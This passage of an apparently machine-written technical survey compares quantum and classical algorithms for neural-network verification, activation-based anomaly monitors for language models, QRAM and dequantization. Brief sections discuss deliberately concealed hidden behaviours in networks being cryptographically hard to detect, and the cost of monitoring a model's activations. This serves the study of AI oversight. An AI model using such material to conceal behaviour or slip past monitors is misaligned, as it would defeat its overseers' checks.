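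Most complexity theorists expect that BQP does not contain the NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a classical computer could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and so could a quantum computer. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Aaronson (2026) wrote in a blog post of 25 November that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt near to him, after AI models had settled several other old questions in complexity theory. That proof would not settle whether BQP contains the NP-complete problems, since BQP may be larger than P.

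Several kinds of evidence support this expectation. The theorem of Bennett and colleagues implies that a fast quantum algorithm for an NP-complete problem would have to use more than black-box queries. Shor's factoring algorithm exploits the structure of the problem, but factoring is probably not NP-complete. Both "yes" and "no" answers to factoring questions have short proofs, and if that were true of an NP-complete problem, NP would equal coNP, which few theorists believe.

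The long record of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm, quantum or classical, is also evidence that none exists, though weaker evidence than it was a year ago. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reprints a two-year-old draft listing reasons to believe various hardness conjectures. Failed attempts were a main reason to believe that the standard algorithms for 3SUM (finding three numbers that add up to zero) and for shortest paths in a network were close to the best possible. AI-discovered algorithms disproved both conjectures in October 2026. The draft also gives a stronger reason to believe P ≠ NP, which has no counterpart for 3SUM: a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would solve all the others too.

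### How structure changes the comparison

An exponential running time can be short or long, depending on its base. 3-SAT shows how much the base matters when comparing quantum and classical methods.

Grover's search ignores the clauses and treats the formula as a black box, so for n variables it needs about 2^(n/2), or 1.414ⁿ, steps. In 1999 Uwe Schöning published a classical algorithm that uses the clauses in a very simple way:

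1. Choose a random assignment.
2. If a clause is broken, pick one of its three variables at random and flip it.
3. Repeat step 2 up to 3n times. If no solution turns up, start again from step 1.

When a clause is unsatisfied, the current assignment differs from any given satisfying assignment on at least one of the clause's three variables, so flipping one of the three at random has at least a one-in-three chance of moving closer to that solution. If the current assignment differs from the solution on j variables, the chance of ever reaching it is about (1/2)^j. Averaged over random starting points, this chance is (3/4)ⁿ, so the algorithm needs about (4/3)ⁿ restarts. Amplitude amplification reduces the number of restarts to its square root, about 1.155ⁿ.

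The table compares the methods on a formula with 200 variables, ignoring polynomial factors. The running time for Monien and Speckenmeyer's 1985 branching algorithm comes from *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026).

| Method | Computer | Growth | Steps for n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every assignment | classical | 2ⁿ | 2 × 10⁶⁰ |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer | classical | 1.618ⁿ | 6 × 10⁴¹ |
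| Grover's search | quantum | 1.414ⁿ | 10³⁰ |
| Schöning | classical | 1.333ⁿ | 10²⁵ |
| Schöning with amplitude amplification | quantum | 1.155ⁿ | 3 × 10¹² |

Schöning's classical algorithm needs about 100,000 times fewer steps than Grover's quantum one. A quantum computer is faster only if it speeds up Schöning's algorithm, which already uses the clauses. Classical algorithms can also be faster than Grover search for verification. A Grover search over all on-off patterns of the 300-neuron collision-avoidance networks would take about 2¹⁵⁰ (10⁴⁵) steps, but Katz and colleagues verified many of these networks' properties on ordinary computers in 2017. A useful quantum verifier would therefore have to speed up branch and bound.

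### Searching a verifier's tree

Grover's algorithm needs a numbered list of cases to search. Branch and bound produces no such list, because the verifier discovers the shape of its tree only by following branches and seeing which ones close. In 2015 Ashley Montanaro published a quantum algorithm for searching a tree like this. Applied to a ReLU verifier, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Each node of the tree is a partial list of neuron signs. A circuit takes a node and computes whether the bounds close it, whether it contains a violation, and otherwise which neuron to split next.
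2. The quantum computer starts at the root and spreads amplitude through the tree with two alternating operations. One mixes each node at an even depth with its children, and the other does the same at odd depths. Both leave nodes that contain a violation unchanged.
3. If the tree contains a violation, part of the starting state is unaffected by the pair of operations. If it doesn't, no such part exists. Phase estimation, the routine that also underlies amplitude estimation, distinguishes the two cases.

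A quantum search of a tree with T nodes and depth d takes about √(Td) steps, compared with up to T for a classical search. Montanaro later extended the approach to branch and bound for optimisation problems. His speedup guarantee was relative to a classical search for an exact optimum, but practical solvers often stop much earlier. In 2022 Chakrabarti and colleagues removed this weakness with an algorithm that gives the same guarantee as the solver. If the solver explores Q nodes before it stops, their algorithm takes about d√Q steps, up to logarithmic factors.

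This is the most relevant quantum speedup for exact verification, because any improvement to the classical splitting rule also shrinks the tree that the quantum computer searches. The speedup grows with the size of the tree. For a depth of 50, and ignoring constants, the classical and quantum algorithms take the same number of steps on a tree with 2,500 nodes. With a million nodes, the quantum algorithm takes 50,000 steps, which is 20 times fewer than the classical one. With a trillion nodes, it takes 50 million, which is 20,000 times fewer. There is no speedup for problems that a classical verifier can settle without splitting.

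The comparison also leaves out some advantages of classical solvers. For instance, they can use information from one branch in another, while the quantum algorithm's rule for each node can depend only on the path to that node. The solver of Li and colleagues, for example, looks for small sets of neuron signs that cannot occur together. Each such conflict rules out every pattern that contains it, anywhere in the tree. In their experiments on handwritten digits, using these conflicts made the solver up to 13 times faster.

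The quantum algorithm also gives weaker evidence that no violation exists. When classical branch and bound finds no violation, it can output the full list of closed cases for a second program to check. The quantum algorithm outputs only that it detected no violation, which is statistical evidence, as with Grover's search. Finally, each quantum step has to compute a node's bounds with a reversible circuit, which for an image network means processing millions of weights.

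### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Every 3-SAT algorithm in the table takes exponential time, and for decades most researchers assumed that this was unavoidable. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi formalized this assumption as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the hypothesis that for some constant c > 0, every classical algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

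In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately disproved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that runs in 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. An internal research version of Claude found the core of the algorithm without human input, and Lean checked a formal version. OpenAI's algorithm also runs in 2^o(n) steps, and it handles clauses of any fixed length. Its exponent is at most a constant times n × log log n / √(log n), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Theorists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month later.

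For large enough formulas, then, a classical computer needs fewer steps than either Grover's 2^(n/2) or the amplified version of Schöning's algorithm. It also gets an exact count of satisfying assignments, which Grover's search does not. A provable asymptotic quantum lead on 3-SAT would now require a quantum algorithm that beats 2^o(n).

But "large enough" is far beyond any real formula. The factor log log n / √(log n) shrinks so slowly that, even if the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would not drop below Grover's n/2 until n passed 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked through the actual algorithm's parameter choices and found that the version in the main text tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The faster version, in an appendix, does so on any formula with fewer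 than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. On any formula that fits in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm is therefore exhaustive search, and both Schöning's algorithm and Grover's need far fewer steps.

The refutation of ETH removed the basis for some theorems about verification. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studied the basic problem of deciding whether a network with d inputs and ℓ layers ever gives a positive output. The known algorithms take time N^((ℓ−1)d), up to a polynomial factor, where N is the length of the network's description. Assuming ETH, no algorithm could have an exponent that grows more slowly than (ℓ + d)². Since that assumption is false, a much faster method for networks with few inputs and layers may exist, although the refutation does not provide one. NP-completeness is unaffected because it does not depend on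 ETH.

### Why the new algorithms do not speed up verification

Even if these algorithms become more practical, translating a network into a 3-SAT formula would remain an obstacle to using them for verification. Each clause can contain only three variables, but a network's output depends on all its inputs through a long calculation. The standard translation therefore breaks the calculation into logic gates. For each gate, it adds a variable for the result and a few clauses that force the result to be correct. A network with n input bits and g gates becomes a formula with about n + g variables.

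For networks, g is much larger than n. Multiplying an 8-bit number by a weight and adding the result to a running total takes a few hundred gates. At 300 gates per weight, a tiny network with 60 input bits and 1,000 weights needs 300,000 gates. If we put n = 300,000 into OpenAI's formula and again assume a hidden constant of 1, the exponent is about 294,000. But the inputs determine the output of every gate, so trying every possible input takes 2⁶⁰ runs of the network, and Grover's search takes about 2³⁰.

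The new algorithms would beat a search over the inputs only for circuits with barely more gates than input bits. In a neural network, each input is usually used in many multiplications, so there are many more gates than input bits. Despite the refutation, Grover's algorithm still has a quadratic advantage over the best known worst-case classical method for general circuits with few inputs and many gates.

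### Hidden behaviours and cryptography

Cryptographers have proved that some hidden behaviours in a neural network are as hard to detect as a cryptographic problem is to solve. The proofs cover behaviours that someone has deliberately concealed, not unwanted ones that arise from ordinary training. A quantum computer would help to detect a concealed behaviour if it could solve the problem used to hide it.

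Quantum computers most directly threaten RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Shor's algorithm breaks RSA by factoring large numbers in polynomial time, and a variant computes the discrete logarithms on which elliptic-curve systems depend. Both exploit hidden periods. Researchers know of no comparable attack on standard ciphers such as AES or on standard hash functions. The main quantum threat to them is Grover's search, and doubling the key length restores the original security margin.

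Lattice problems were also expected to resist quantum computers, but in late 2026 this became less clear. The central lattice problem, learning with errors (LWE), is to find a secret list of numbers from many equations such as 3s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 5 (mod 17), each with a small random error. Ordinary elimination would solve the equations if they were exact, but it adds the errors together until they hide the secret. In the generic form of LWE, the coefficients are all independent. The structured forms, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, generate many equations from a few coefficients, which makes keys shorter but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

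On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. An internal Claude model found the algorithm. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where n is the size of each structured block and k is the number of blocks. For fixed k this is quasi-polynomial, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. Aaronson, in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), no longer considers Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers.

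As with the ETH algorithms, the speedup appears only at enormous sizes. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US government's two main standards for encryption and signatures that should resist quantum attack, keep n fixed at 256 and increase k for more security. For n = 256, n^(log₂ n) is just 2⁶⁴, but the constants and the dependence on k push the number of operations far above that. CIRG estimated that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than the best earlier attacks need. The panel expects improvements, but does not know whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations that already use the standards to change nothing for now.

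Generic LWE remains unbroken. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and other results in the same release strengthened the theoretical case for them. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence of their security. A quantum computer could thus, in principle, expose a hidden behaviour whose concealment depends on factoring, and perhaps one that depends on structured lattices if the new attack improves greatly. Nobody knows how it could expose one that depends on generic LWE.

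Some cryptography in use today may also be weaker against classical computers than people believed. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the systems that protect the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results.

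## Quantum algorithms for anomaly detection and the cost of loading data

The quantum speedups that seem achievable for verification are mostly quadratic, but researchers have claimed exponential ones for anomaly detection. Several published algorithms score how anomalous a data point is in time that grows logarithmically with the number of training points or their dimension. They store long vectors in the amplitudes of a few qubits and do linear algebra on them. The claims hold only if the data can be loaded into the qubits quickly, which is hard when the data start out in an ordinary computer.

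### Linear algebra on amplitudes

Twelve qubits have 2¹² = 4,096 amplitudes, so they can hold a vector of 4,096 numbers. The squared sizes of the amplitudes must add up to 1, so the program first divides the vector by its length and stores the length separately. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes a single qubit with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8. A table of a million vectors with 4,096 entries each would fit in 32 qubits.

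Computing a Mahalanobis distance involves solving linear equations, which a quantum computer might help with. In the earlier example of a monitor with two activations, let C be the table of correlations, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and let u be a new input's deviation from normal. The squared distance is uᵀC⁻¹u. To compute it, we solve Cx = u for x, then take the inner product of u and x.

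C multiplies any vector along (1, 1) by 1.8 and any vector along (1, −1) by 0.2. These directions are its eigenvectors, and the factors are its eigenvalues. To solve the equations, we split u into parts along the two eigenvectors and divide each part by its eigenvalue. The suspicious deviation (1.2, −1.2) has a squared length of 2.88 and lies entirely along (1, −1), so its squared distance is 2.88/0.2 = 14.4. The ordinary deviation (1.2, 1.2) has the same squared length but lies along (1, 1), so its squared distance is 2.88/1.8 = 1.6.

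Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, showed how a quantum computer can do this division on amplitudes. Their algorithm, HHL for short, works like this:

1. Prepare a state whose amplitudes are the entries of u, scaled to length 1.
2. Use phase estimation to write the eigenvalue of each direction into a second register. This requires a circuit for e^(−iCt), an operation that rotates the phase of each direction at a speed set by its eigenvalue.
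3. Rotate an extra qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is proportional to 1 divided by the eigenvalue.
4. Undo step 2 and measure the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the first register now holds x, scaled to length 1. If it is 0, start again.

In the example, step 3 can give an amplitude of at most 1, which goes to the direction with eigenvalue 0.2. The other direction gets 0.2/1.8, or 1/9, so step 4 succeeds one time in 81 for the ordinary deviation. The ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, here 9, is the condition number κ. For an N × N matrix with few nonzero entries per row, HHL takes time polynomial in log N and κ, while Harrow and colleagues estimate that classical methods take time of about N√κ.

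### What the speedup depends on

*Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* (Aaronson, 2015) lists four conditions that an application must meet to keep HHL's exponential speedup. The first is that the computer can prepare the state for u quickly. If loading N numbers takes N steps, the loading time alone cancels the speedup. Loading is especially difficult when a few entries dominate the vector. Aaronson noted that if HHL kept its exponential speedup for a vector with a single 1 in an unknown position, it would break the square-root limit on black-box search.

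The computer must also apply e^(−iCt) quickly. Methods exist for sparse matrices, but a table of correlations between activations usually has few zeros. Quantum principal component analysis instead uses copies of a random quantum state. Suppose we centre the training vectors on their average, pick one at random with a probability proportional to its squared length, and prepare it as a quantum state. The statistics of this random state depend only on C, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. Partially swapping many fresh copies with the working register, one after another, has nearly the same effect as applying e^(−iCt) to the register. For an error of ε this takes on the order of t²/ε copies, so t = 10 and ε = 0.01 would take about 10,000 copies, and the computer has to load each one.

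The condition number κ must also stay small. If the correlation in the example rises from 0.8 to 0.99, κ rises from 9 to 199. This is awkward for monitoring, because the same strong correlations make the Mahalanobis distance more informative than a separate threshold for each activation.

Finally, the user must need only a little information about x. The survey *Quantum algorithms* stresses that HHL takes a quantum state as input and produces another as output. Reading out all N entries of x takes on the order of N repetitions. Monitoring meets this condition well because an anomaly score is a single number.

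Higher precision also increases the running time. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) reduced the time to prepare the state x within an error ε from a power of 1/ε to a power of log(1/ε). But estimating a number from that state by repeated measurement still takes about 1/ε² runs, or 10,000 for an error of 0.01. Amplitude estimation lowers this to about 1/ε.

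### Quantum anomaly detectors

*Quantum machine learning for quantum anomaly detection* (Liu and Rebentrost, 2017) gives quantum versions of two standard anomaly detectors. Each takes circuits that prepare M normal quantum states of dimension d, plus a circuit that prepares the new state, and outputs one score.

Their first detector uses kernel principal component analysis, which compares the new point's deviation with the directions in which normal data vary. If z is the deviation scaled to length 1, the score is 1 − zᵀCz. With C scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, the suspicious deviation in the example scores 0.9 and the ordinary one 0.1. Because z always has length 1, the score depends only on the direction of the deviation. A monitor would need to estimate the deviation's size separately to avoid raising alarms over tiny deviations in unusual directions.

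The second detector, a one-class support vector machine, fits a plane to the normal data and scores a new point by its distance from the plane. HHL can fit the plane by solving M linear equations whose coefficients are the similarities between pairs of training states.

Both detectors come in two versions. The simpler version estimates similarities on the quantum computer one pair at a time and needs resources polynomial in M and log d. The faster version needs resources polynomial in log M and log d, but it requires a circuit that prepares all M training states in superposition. Its logarithmic scaling also depends on accepting an error of about 1/log(Md). For a million states of dimension 4,096, that error is about 0.03, and the first detector's score runs from 0 to 1.

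*Quantum algorithms for anomaly detection using amplitude estimation* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for classical data, which takes a table of M training points with d features each, plus a new point. The algorithm estimates each feature's mean and variance, assumes the features are independent and normally distributed, and outputs the logarithm of the new point's probability density. A low value signals an anomaly. The claimed running time is on the order of d³ log(Md)/ε³, compared with Md for a classical program. The speedup is exponential only in M, and only if d and 1/ε grow no faster than log M. Because it assumes independence, the algorithm also cannot detect the anomaly in the two-activation example.

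Guo and colleagues also found that an earlier quantum algorithm for the same task does not work, because one of its steps needs the data as binary digits but the algorithm holds them as amplitudes. Liang and colleagues had published that algorithm in 2019 and claimed an exponential speedup in both M and d.

Yu, Rao and colleagues (2025) dropped the independence assumption in *Quantum-assited anomaly detection with multivariate Gaussian distribution*. Their quantum computer estimates the means and all the covariances, and a classical computer then scores new points using the same quadratic form as the Mahalanobis distance. The claimed time is d²κ²(d + κ)² log(M)/ε², compared with d²(M + d) classically. For a million training points with 4,096 features, κ = 10 and ε = 1, the quantum formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps and the classical one 2 × 10¹³. Yu and colleagues recommend the method for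 data with few dimensions.

The last two comparisons are with a classical program that reads every training point, but one that can tolerate the same error needs only a random sample. Estimating the average of numbers between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 samples, whether the training set has a million points or a trillion. Yu and colleagues' quantum estimate of a mean needs about the same number of repetitions, so it has no advantage over sampling.

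The algorithm of Guo and colleagues does worse than classical sampling. With 20 features and an allowed error of 0.1 in ln P, each feature's contribution must be accurate to about 0.005. Sampling achieves this with about 40,000 points, which means reading 800,000 numbers. For a million training points, the formula for the quantum algorithm gives 2 × 10⁸ steps. Both counts leave out constant factors. Using sampling here is a simple case of dequantization, which means finding a classical algorithm that comes close to a quantum one.

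### Quantum random access memory

Guo et al. and Yu et al. both assume that a quantum computer can look up entries in a table of training data in time that grows with the logarithm of the table's size. A device called quantum random access memory (QRAM) would do this. Given a superposition of addresses, it attaches to each address the classical value stored there. The values arrive as binary digits, and a rotation controlled by those digits can turn them into amplitudes, as *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Statisticians and Data Scientists* (2021) explains.

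We can picture a QRAM as a binary tree with the N stored values at its tips. At each fork, the next bit of the address sends the signal left or right, so a signal reaches one of four billion values after 32 forks. A superposition of all addresses takes every path at once, so all N − 1 forks have to work, whereas a single address needs only the forks along its own path.

Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, distinguish active and passive designs. In an active design, classical control equipment operates the forks, for instance by firing laser pulses or correcting errors. Each access then takes about N operations, many of which can run at the same time. Equipment on that scale is itself a large parallel computer. Jaques and Rattew showed that if it were reprogrammed to do the linear algebra directly, it would generally finish as quickly as the quantum algorithm. The one exception they found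 was for sparse matrices on machines so large that wiring length matters but signal delays do not, and they considered this the least realistic case they studied. Aaronson made the same objection to HHL in 2015, noting that a classical machine with one processor per stored number can solve n linear equations in about log² n steps.

In a passive design, the signal travels through the tree with no outside control, so nothing can correct errors along the way. Jaques and Rattew concluded that each component would need an error rate of about 1/N or less, and that none of the proposals they examined could provide large-scale passive memory with few resources. The required error rate is still in dispute. *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Statisticians and Data Scientists* cites 2021 work by Hann and colleagues that found QRAM more robust to noise than earlier critics had thought.

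The objections are weaker for small memories. Jaques and Rattew accept that engineers might overcome them for up to about 2³⁰ bits. At 2²⁰ bits, an ordinary quantum circuit can do the lookup with about one gate per bit. A million activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, at 8 bits per number, take about 2³⁵ bits, which is about 32 times the larger of those sizes. No QRAM of useful size is available yet. Corli, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms for Anomaly Detection*, knew of no working example, and *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) describes the technology as underdeveloped.

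### Loading data as a stream

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa et al., 2026) introduces quantum oracle sketching, a method that doesn't need QRAM. The computer receives randomly chosen data points one at a time. For each point, it applies a small phase rotation to the amplitude for that point's address, then discards the point. After enough points, the combined rotations approximate the operation that a lookup in superposition would perform.

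For a table of N values, one lookup with error ε takes on the order of N/ε data points, and an algorithm with Q lookups takes on the order of NQ²/ε. With 4,096 values and an error of 1%, that is about 400,000 data points for one lookup and 40 million for ten. Zhao and colleagues proved that this scaling is optimal, so the running time is at least proportional to N. The exponential saving is in memory, and they state that a classical computer with enough memory to hold the data has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice.

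Memory is not a serious constraint for a monitor like the one above. Its table of correlations has 17 million entries, which take up 67 megabytes at four bytes each.

The circuits are also long. *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) compiled the rotations for a small DNA-matching task with 512 addresses. One lookup built from 1,024 samples took about 398,000 two-qubit gates, even after repeated rotations at the same address were merged. Markidis concluded that such circuits are too deep for current quantum computers.

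### Scoring a language model's activations

Suppose a language model has ten billion parameters, and a monitor records a vector of 4,096 activations each time the model processes a token (a word or part of a word). Processing one token takes about ten billion multiply-adds, one per parameter. Computing the Mahalanobis distance takes another 17 million, as calculated earlier, so the monitor adds about 0.2% to the computation needed to run the model. A quantum computer that computed the distance instantly would save at most that 0.2%.

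A real quantum computer would first have to load the vector. Setting 4,096 arbitrary amplitudes in 12 qubits takes about 4,000 rotations, and because measurement destroys the state, the computer has to reload the vector for each repetition. If reaching an error of 1% takes 10,000 repetitions, loading alone takes 41 million operations, more than the 17 million in the whole classical calculation. Amplitude estimation would need only about 300 rounds, each of which prepares the state and then reverses the preparation, for a total of about 2.6 million operations. That is fewer than the classical calculation needs, but it excludes the work of applying the correlation table. At a microsecond per operation, this loading would take 2.6 seconds, thousands of times longer than a graphics chip needs to compute the whole classical score.

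Using a quantum computer to speed up the preparation of the table instead would save little, because with a million training vectors, running the model accounts for 99.8% of the work. Producing each vector takes ten billion multiply-adds, and adding it to the table takes only another 17 million. Inverting the finished table, which is done once, takes only as much computation as processing seven tokens. Even an algorithm whose own running time grows only with log M still requires running the model M times to produce the training vectors.

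A faster method would be more useful for a monitor that looks for unusual combinations of activations across all layers of the model. With 40 layers, the combined vector has 163,840 entries and the correlation table has 27 billion, so scoring one token would take more than twice as much computation as running the model. But a quantum computer would need access to those 27 billion entries, or to many copies of the training data, which brings back the loading problem. An engineer can also avoid using the full table by keeping only the 100 directions in which normal activations vary most and measuring how far a new vector lies outside them. This takes about 16 million multiply-adds per vector, but it treats all the remaining directions alike.

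### Data that are quantum states from the start

The loading objection does not apply if the data are already quantum states, because the detector then needs no QRAM. Liu and Rebentrost had this case in mind. One use they suggest is testing manufactured quantum circuits, where working circuits produce the normal states and an unusual state points to a faulty circuit.

A classical detector is at a disadvantage here because it first has to turn the states into numbers by measuring many copies of each, a procedure called tomography. A full description of a noisy 12-qubit state has about 17 million independent numbers. The quantum detector can instead estimate the similarity of two states directly. The activations of a neural network on ordinary chips are already numbers, so a classical monitor of such a network does not need tomography.

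Even for quantum data, Liu and Rebentrost's detectors need many copies of each state. Quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown state, so the source has to produce it repeatedly. The strongest claims, for versions that scale with log M, also require a controllable circuit that can prepare any of the training states on demand, which a tester may not have for an unfamiliar device. These versions apply only to pure states, which contain no random noise. Real devices usually produce noisy states, for which Liu and Rebentrost showed that the required resources grow logarithmically with d but still polynomially with the number of training states.

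## Classical algorithms that match the quantum ones

The exponential speedups claimed for quantum anomaly detection assume a QRAM that gives fast access to the training data. Even if engineers could build one, most of the speedups would still shrink to polynomial ones, because an ordinary computer can also run a fast algorithm on data stored in the form the quantum algorithms need. Ewin Tang discovered this in 2018.

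### The recommendation problem

In March 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash presented a quantum algorithm for recommending products. Its input is a table with a row for each of m users and a column for each of n products, where a large entry means that the user likes the product. If the users fall into a few types, say k, then each row is roughly a mixture of the same k patterns, and the table is close to one of rank k. The algorithm projects a user's row onto the strongest patterns and measures the result, which gives a product the user probably likes. Its running time was polynomial in k and only logarithmic in m and n, while the best classical methods then known took time polynomial in m and n, according to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024).

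Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum recommendation algorithm was one of the strongest candidates for an exponential speedup in machine learning, partly because they specified how to store the data. Tang tried to prove that any classical algorithm would be exponentially slower, but instead found one that wasn't. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) describes this algorithm, which also takes time polynomial in k and logarithmic in m and n.

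The storage scheme keeps a binary tree for each row of the table. Each leaf holds the square and sign of one entry, and each fork holds the sum of the two squares or sums below it. For the row x = (3, 4), the leaves hold 9 and 16, and the root holds 25, the squared length of x. Kerenidis and Prakash used these sums to rotate qubits to the right amplitudes. A classical program can use them to draw a random position in the row, here by starting at the root and going left with probability 9/25 or right with probability 16/25. For a row of n entries, this takes about log n steps.

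The tree therefore provides what researchers call sample-and-query access to x, which is the ability to do three things quickly:

- read any entry xᵢ
- read the length ‖x‖
- draw an index i with probability xᵢ²/‖x‖²

Measuring a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of a vector x gives index i with probability proportional to |x_i|². Tang argued that anyone who assumes a quantum computer can prepare such states quickly should also assume that a classical algorithm can quickly sample indices with the same probabilities.

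### Estimating an inner product

The basic tool is a way to estimate the inner product of two long vectors, x·y = Σ xᵢyᵢ, without reading all of either one. Draw an index i from x and compute Z = ‖x‖² yᵢ/xᵢ. The average value of Z is

Σ (xᵢ²/‖x‖²) × ‖x‖² yᵢ/xᵢ = Σ xᵢyᵢ,

which is the inner product. The average of Z² is Σ (xᵢ²/‖x‖²) × ‖x‖⁴ yᵢ²/xᵢ² = ‖x‖²‖y‖², so the variance is ‖x‖²‖y‖² − (x·y)².

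For x = (3, 4) and y = (1, 2), the program draws the first index with probability 0.36 and gets Z = 25 × 1/3 = 8.33. It draws the second with probability 0.64 and gets Z = 25 × 2/4 = 12.5. The average is 3 + 8 = 11, which is the correct inner product. The variance is 25 × 5 − 121 = 4, so a single draw is typically off by 2. Averaging 400 draws reduces the typical error to 0.1.

About 1/ε² draws give an error of ε‖x‖‖y‖, however many entries the vectors have. Choosing positions uniformly would not work as well, because it could miss a huge entry that dominates the sum. The guarantee is weak when x and y are nearly perpendicular, because the error can then exceed the inner product itself, which is much smaller than ‖x‖‖y‖.

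### Finding the main patterns by sampling

Tang combined this estimator with a method that Frieze, Kannan and Vempala had published in 1998 for finding the strongest patterns in a table A:

1. Draw r rows, each with a probability proportional to its squared length, and rescale them to equal length.
2. Draw c columns from those rows. For each one, pick one of the r rows at random, draw a position from it, and take that column, rescaled.
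3. Compute the main patterns of the small r × c table by standard methods, which takes about r²c steps.
4. Describe each main pattern of A as a combination of the r sampled rows. The program stores only the row numbers and r coefficients, since writing out a pattern would take n steps.

To recommend a product, the program estimates the inner products of the user's row with the sampled rows and combines them with the stored coefficients. It then draws a product from the resulting mixture by rejection sampling, which means drawing a candidate from one of the sampled rows and accepting it with a probability that corrects for the difference between that row and the mixture.

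A few rows suffice because the bound on the sampling error depends on how many rows are drawn, not on how many there are. Suppose the rows of A are the centred training vectors of an anomaly detector, and C is their table of correlations, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. Then C is exactly the average of aaᵀ/‖a‖² over rows a drawn as in step 1. If we estimate C by averaging over r draws, the total error over all its entries (the square root of the summed squares) is typically at most 1/√r. With 10,000 draws, each eigenvalue is off by about 0.01 at most, which is accurate enough to estimate an eigenvalue of 0.2 but not one of 0.001.

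The method therefore works well when a few directions hold most of the variation. The stable rank s measures this. It is the sum of the eigenvalues of C divided by the largest one, and it never exceeds the ordinary rank. In the earlier example with two activations, the eigenvalues were 1.8 and 0.2, so s is about 1.1. If all n eigenvalues are equal, s is n.

### Extending the method to anomaly detection

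Chia, Gilyén and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning*, turned Tang's method into a general toolkit. They showed that a program with sample-and-query access to two matrices can get approximate access of nearly the same kind to their product, and to the result of applying a smooth function to a matrix's singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA). Several learning methods then need only the right function:

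- Principal component analysis uses a step function that keeps one eigenvalue and sets the others to zero. The eigenvalues have to be far enough apart to separate.
- Regression, or solving linear equations, uses 1/x for singular values above a cutoff and zero below it.
- A support vector machine also comes down to linear equations, once the program has multiplied the data table by its own transpose.

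Liu and Rebentrost's two quantum anomaly detectors use the same operations. The first, which scores a new point z by 1 − zᵀCz, is even simpler to estimate classically. A classical computer draws a training row a, draws two positions j and k from it independently, and computes ‖a‖² × (zⱼ/aⱼ) × (zₖ/aₖ). This number has average zᵀCz, and its square has average at most 1 because z has length 1. Ten thousand repetitions therefore give the score to within about 0.01 after reading a few tens of thousands of numbers, regardless of how many training vectors there are or how many dimensions they have. A quantum computer using amplitude estimation would need a few hundred repetitions, so its advantage is roughly quadratic in the error and no longer exponential in the size of the data.

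### How much slower the classical algorithms are

Tang's first algorithm was polynomial but had enormous exponents, which later work has greatly reduced. *An Improved Classical Singular Value Transformation for Quantum Machine Learning* (Bakshi and Tang, 2023) avoids step 3, the decomposition of the sampled table, by approximating the required function with a polynomial and evaluating it one term at a time on sampled matrices. *A simple analysis of a quantum-inspired algorithm for solving low-rank linear systems* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) further reduces the dependence on the condition number.

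In the table, κ is the largest singular value of A divided by the smallest one the algorithm has to keep, and ε is the error. The last column uses s = κ = 10 and ε = 0.1. The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and the papers measure ε in somewhat different ways, so only large differences between the rows are meaningful.

| Algorithm | Task | Growth in time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
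| Tang | recommendation | s¹² κ²⁴ / ε¹² | 10⁴⁸ |
| Chia and colleagues | recommendation | s³ κ¹⁶ / ε⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Chia and colleagues | linear equations | s³ κ²⁸ / ε⁶ | 10³⁷ |
| Bakshi and Tang | both | s² κ¹¹ / ε² | 10¹⁵ |
| Chen and colleagues | linear equations | s² κ⁶ / ε² | 10¹⁰ |
| Quantum, with QRAM | both | √s κ / ε | 300 |

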